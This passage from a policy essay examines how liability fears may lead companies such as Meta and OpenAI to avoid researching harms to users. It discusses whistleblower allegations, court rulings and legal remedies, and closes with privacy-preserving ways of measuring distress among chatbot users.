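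Adding liability for negligence does not change the model's results, because companies take just enough care to avoid being liable. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so customers do not need to know the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still gains from testing, because it can set a better price once it knows how much harm it will have to pay for.

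This suggests that a company's liability should depend on the harm and not on what the company knew. American law only partly works that way, because punitive damages still depend on knowledge. An internal finding of harm can therefore increase what a company owes.

The model fits chatbots imperfectly. In the model, companies choose their level of care before they learn the risk, so testing can't lead to a safer product. But making the product safer is the main reason to test a chatbot that engineers can retrain. Customers in the model also reason well about why a company stays silent, which few parents do. Finally, strict liability has the effect described in the model only if victims are fully compensated, and no payment can fully compensate for a death. These differences make testing more valuable to society than the model implies, but not necessarily more profitable for companies.

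### Meta after the 2021 leak

On September 15, 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's effect on teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed top executives that he was considering "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also complained that Meta looked worse than its peers because it reported more child abuse material. The email became public in early 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit, according to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article in The Verge.

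The headline of 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* overstates his email, in which he raised a question and praised the research. Two executives replied in favor of continuing the research, though one, Javier Olivan, suggested limiting it to areas where the company saw a clear correlation with its products. That would be a poor rule, since a company often needs research to find the correlation. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from centralizing the research teams to disbanding them. Meta chose to centralize them, which gave it more control over who could see sensitive work. A Meta spokesman said the company was proud of its research and continued to use it to improve its products.

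Zuckerberg's complaint was about leaks and the press, not about the law. The later evidence concerns lawyers.

### The virtual reality allegations

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that after 2021 the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the aim was to "establish plausible deniability", according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Savage said Meta had explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

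In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) wrote to senators that lawyers rejected entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and told researchers to change others to collect less incriminating information. He said lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after the 2021 leak. He also alleged that Meta erased data about sexual harm to a child, although the child's mother had consented to the interview.

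Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. Its spokespeople said that lawyers never edit results, that the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. In another statement, Meta described the allegations as a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. Savage (2025) disputes that statement in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*.

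The 180 studies show that Meta continued some of this research, which the whistleblowers do not dispute. Sattizahn says that the whistleblowers carried out many of those studies themselves, under restrictions. The two sides contradict each other on whether lawyers edited results, and the drafts from before and after legal review would show who is right.

Four documents from a related case support part of the whistleblowers' account, though they concern research on teenagers' mental health, not virtual reality. They are messages that Meta researchers exchanged in 2022 and 2023. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes one message about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of litigation risk. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not keep the messages confidential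 as legal advice. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California judges looked at the same documents in January 2026 and sided with Meta. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the advice both still existed. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the D.C. Court of Appeals still refused in July to overturn Williams's order because the order was not a "clear and indisputable error". That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't settle which judges were right.

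The judges disagreed about confidentiality but not about whether lawyers had tried to shape the research. The documents are therefore good evidence that the prospect of lawsuits affected what Meta studied, though they do not show how many studies Meta lost as a result.

### Is the same thing happening at AI companies?

There is much less public evidence from AI companies. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. But his team studied the economy, not users' mental health.

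David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and wrote that the company's culture was "broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he criticized OpenAI for working by trial and error, which he said guarantees periodic failures. OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures. Around the same time, the company parted ways with three researchers it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). Neither episode is known to be connected to research on harm to users.

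OpenAI had a different problem after its study with MIT: it had done the research and published it, but did not act on it promptly. The study gave its safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea stalled for months, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

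OpenAI's failure to search chats for distress in the spring of 2025 looks more like deliberate ignorance, but no public evidence shows that fear of liability was the reason. The company has since started to measure more. While a family was suing it, OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress, and it says it uses AI judges to look for misbehavior by its models across millions of conversations. Lawsuits may discourage a company from studying harm, but they may also push it to do so, because a company that has already been sued needs to know what else might go wrong.

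### A duty to look

A standing duty to monitor, like the one drug companies have, addresses the problem most directly because failing to look is itself a violation. In the example above, the company loses only $200,000 by testing, so a modest fine for not testing would change its decision. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate what companies find out, it should also require them to disclose their findings.

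Regulators can't list every harm that companies should look for, and companies may test only what the rules specify. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A chatbot rule might similarly require a monthly count of suicidal messages and omit delusions. Regulators would have to keep updating the list, and small companies would have to pay for measurements that might find nothing.

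A common duty would also reduce the publicity problem that bothered Zuckerberg, because a company that publishes a rate of distress looks uniquely dangerous only when others do not publish comparable rates. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece calling for regular reports on mental health risks, names YouTube, Meta and Reddit as companies that already publish other kinds of safety data.

### Treating ignorance as knowledge

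Constructive knowledge, the rule that treats a company as knowing what it should have known, makes ignorance less profitable without requiring any particular test. Suppose a study has a one-in-four chance of finding harm, and such a finding would cost a company $40 million in redesign and damages. Not running the study saves the company $10 million on average. If courts would treat it as having known in half the cases where the study would have found harm, the saving falls to $5 million.

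Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects that a chatbot is making users delusional and cancels a study to avoid finding out would probably meet both conditions, but a company that never thought of the study would meet neither.

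Both doctrines have drawbacks. Judges and juries know that harm occurred, so they may conclude too easily that a careful company would have run the study that would have detected it. Companies may respond by running many inexpensive studies to make themselves look diligent.

Wilful blindness is hard to prove if the reason for cancelling a study appears only in legal advice. The Los Angeles judge who considered Meta's documents held that advice about the direction of future research stays confidential unless someone destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs can tell a jury that a company did not publish its research, but they may not be able to show the jury the legal advice behind that decision.

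The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends this confidentiality by arguing that lawyers routinely help employees avoid careless wording, such as calling something "negligence" when they are only guessing. The argument has some merit, as Facebook's badly worded slide about one in three teenage girls showed. It is much weaker when lawyers advise employees not to ask a question about children's safety.

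### Protecting good-faith research

A research safe harbor would reduce a company's legal risk when its research finds harm. US hospitals already have a similar protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organizations, and patients generally cannot use those analyses in malpractice suits. Patients can still use their medical records as evidence.

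Legislators could write a comparable rule for chatbots. For example, the rule could bar courts from counting a study toward punitive damages if the company planned it in advance, sent the full results to a regulator within 30 days and acted on them. Families could still use the chats, the design records and the study itself to prove what caused the harm.

Protecting a company's internal research from use in lawsuits would hurt plaintiffs, because that research can be the best evidence that the company knew about a harm. A company might also label every awkward memo "research" to protect it. The protection should therefore end if the company hides the result or publicly contradicts it.

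### Letting outsiders look

If outside researchers can get a company's data, the company no longer decides alone which questions get studied. Meta tried a limited version of this for the 2020 US election. It worked with academics and gave up the right to restrict their findings, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". A company can also refuse that permission. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an earlier Meta project shared very little usable data, and that the company disabled the accounts of some researchers who tried to collect their own.

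A legal right of access would fix this, but it would intrude on privacy more than access to public social media posts does, because people write to a chatbot believing that they are alone. Limiting access to university researchers would not be enough of a safeguard, since Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic's app. Researchers could instead send their analysis to run on the company's computers and receive only totals. An auditor would then have to check that the company ran it honestly.

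### Whistleblowers can make hiding harder and looking rarer

Whistleblower protection reduces a company's incentive to hide a finding, since any researcher who knows about it might tell a regulator. Courts can also make findings harder to hide. In December 2025, a federal judge refused to stop a former Meta researcher from testifying in a deposition about what the company considered confidential legal advice (Eslinger (2025), in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*).

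But a company that expects every finding to become public faces something close to mandatory disclosure, which leads companies to test less in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Zuckerberg made nearly the same point when he wrote that leaks made it harder to study social problems. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor, so that a company can't respond to the risk of leaks by closing its research team. To preserve users' privacy, the law could protect disclosures to regulators and let employees take summaries and internal messages, but not raw chats.

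### The cost of reading intimate conversations

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that more measurement is good, but measuring distress means examining what people say when they are most vulnerable. A former reader of ChatGPT conversations felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. Some users would reasonably rather go without a safety check than have a stranger read about their marriage or abortion.

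Software can classify chats and keep only the labels, as OpenAI and MIT's study did. This means no person has to read the chats, but it hides little from the company, which still holds them. OpenAI's AI judges, by contrast, quote evidence of the problems they find, so their reports can contain parts of private conversations.

Differential privacy protects people when a company publishes totals. The company adds random noise to each total, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak).

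Suppose a sample of 100,000 users includes 150 who show signs of dependence. With ε at 0.5, the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of about 3, while random sampling already contributes about 12, so the added noise barely increases the total error. It matters much more for small groups, because noise of 3 is larger than a count of two teenagers in one town.

A stronger method hides the answer from the company itself. A classifier on the user's phone could send its true answer half the time and the result of a coin flip the other half. The company would then receive:

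share of "yes" answers = 0.25 + 0.5 × prevalence

Randomized response can estimate how common a problem is without revealing whose "yes" was real, but the coin flips add noise that makes rare problems hard to measure. With a million users, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, which is too large to measure a rate of 0.15% well. With 100 million users, it is about 0.009 points, which is small enough to detect a doubling easily. The method could therefore work for ChatGPT but not for a small companion app. A classifier small enough to run on a phone would also probably make more mistakes than a larger one.

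### What anonymous counts cannot do

With a true rate of 0.15%, fewer than one in 200 of those "yes" answers would come from someone who showed signs of dependence, so the company could not use them to find a person in danger. The phone could still show helpline details on its own, but it could not alert a parent or a trusted contact without identifying the user.

Anonymous totals also make it impossible to follow the same people from month to month, link their use to hospital records, or notify the people affected by a bad update.

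A company can track harm across all users with anonymous counts and help individuals through a separate, small, tightly controlled system that uses personal information. OpenAI reports that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, with little effect on ordinary chats. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and a mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT responds to them later. Users should be able to see and correct such notes.

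Companies can also use privacy as an excuse for not looking, as Sattizahn accuses Meta of doing in the virtual reality case. Such an excuse can be judged against what else the company does with people's conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. A company that allows this would have trouble arguing that an anonymous count of users in distress is too intrusive.
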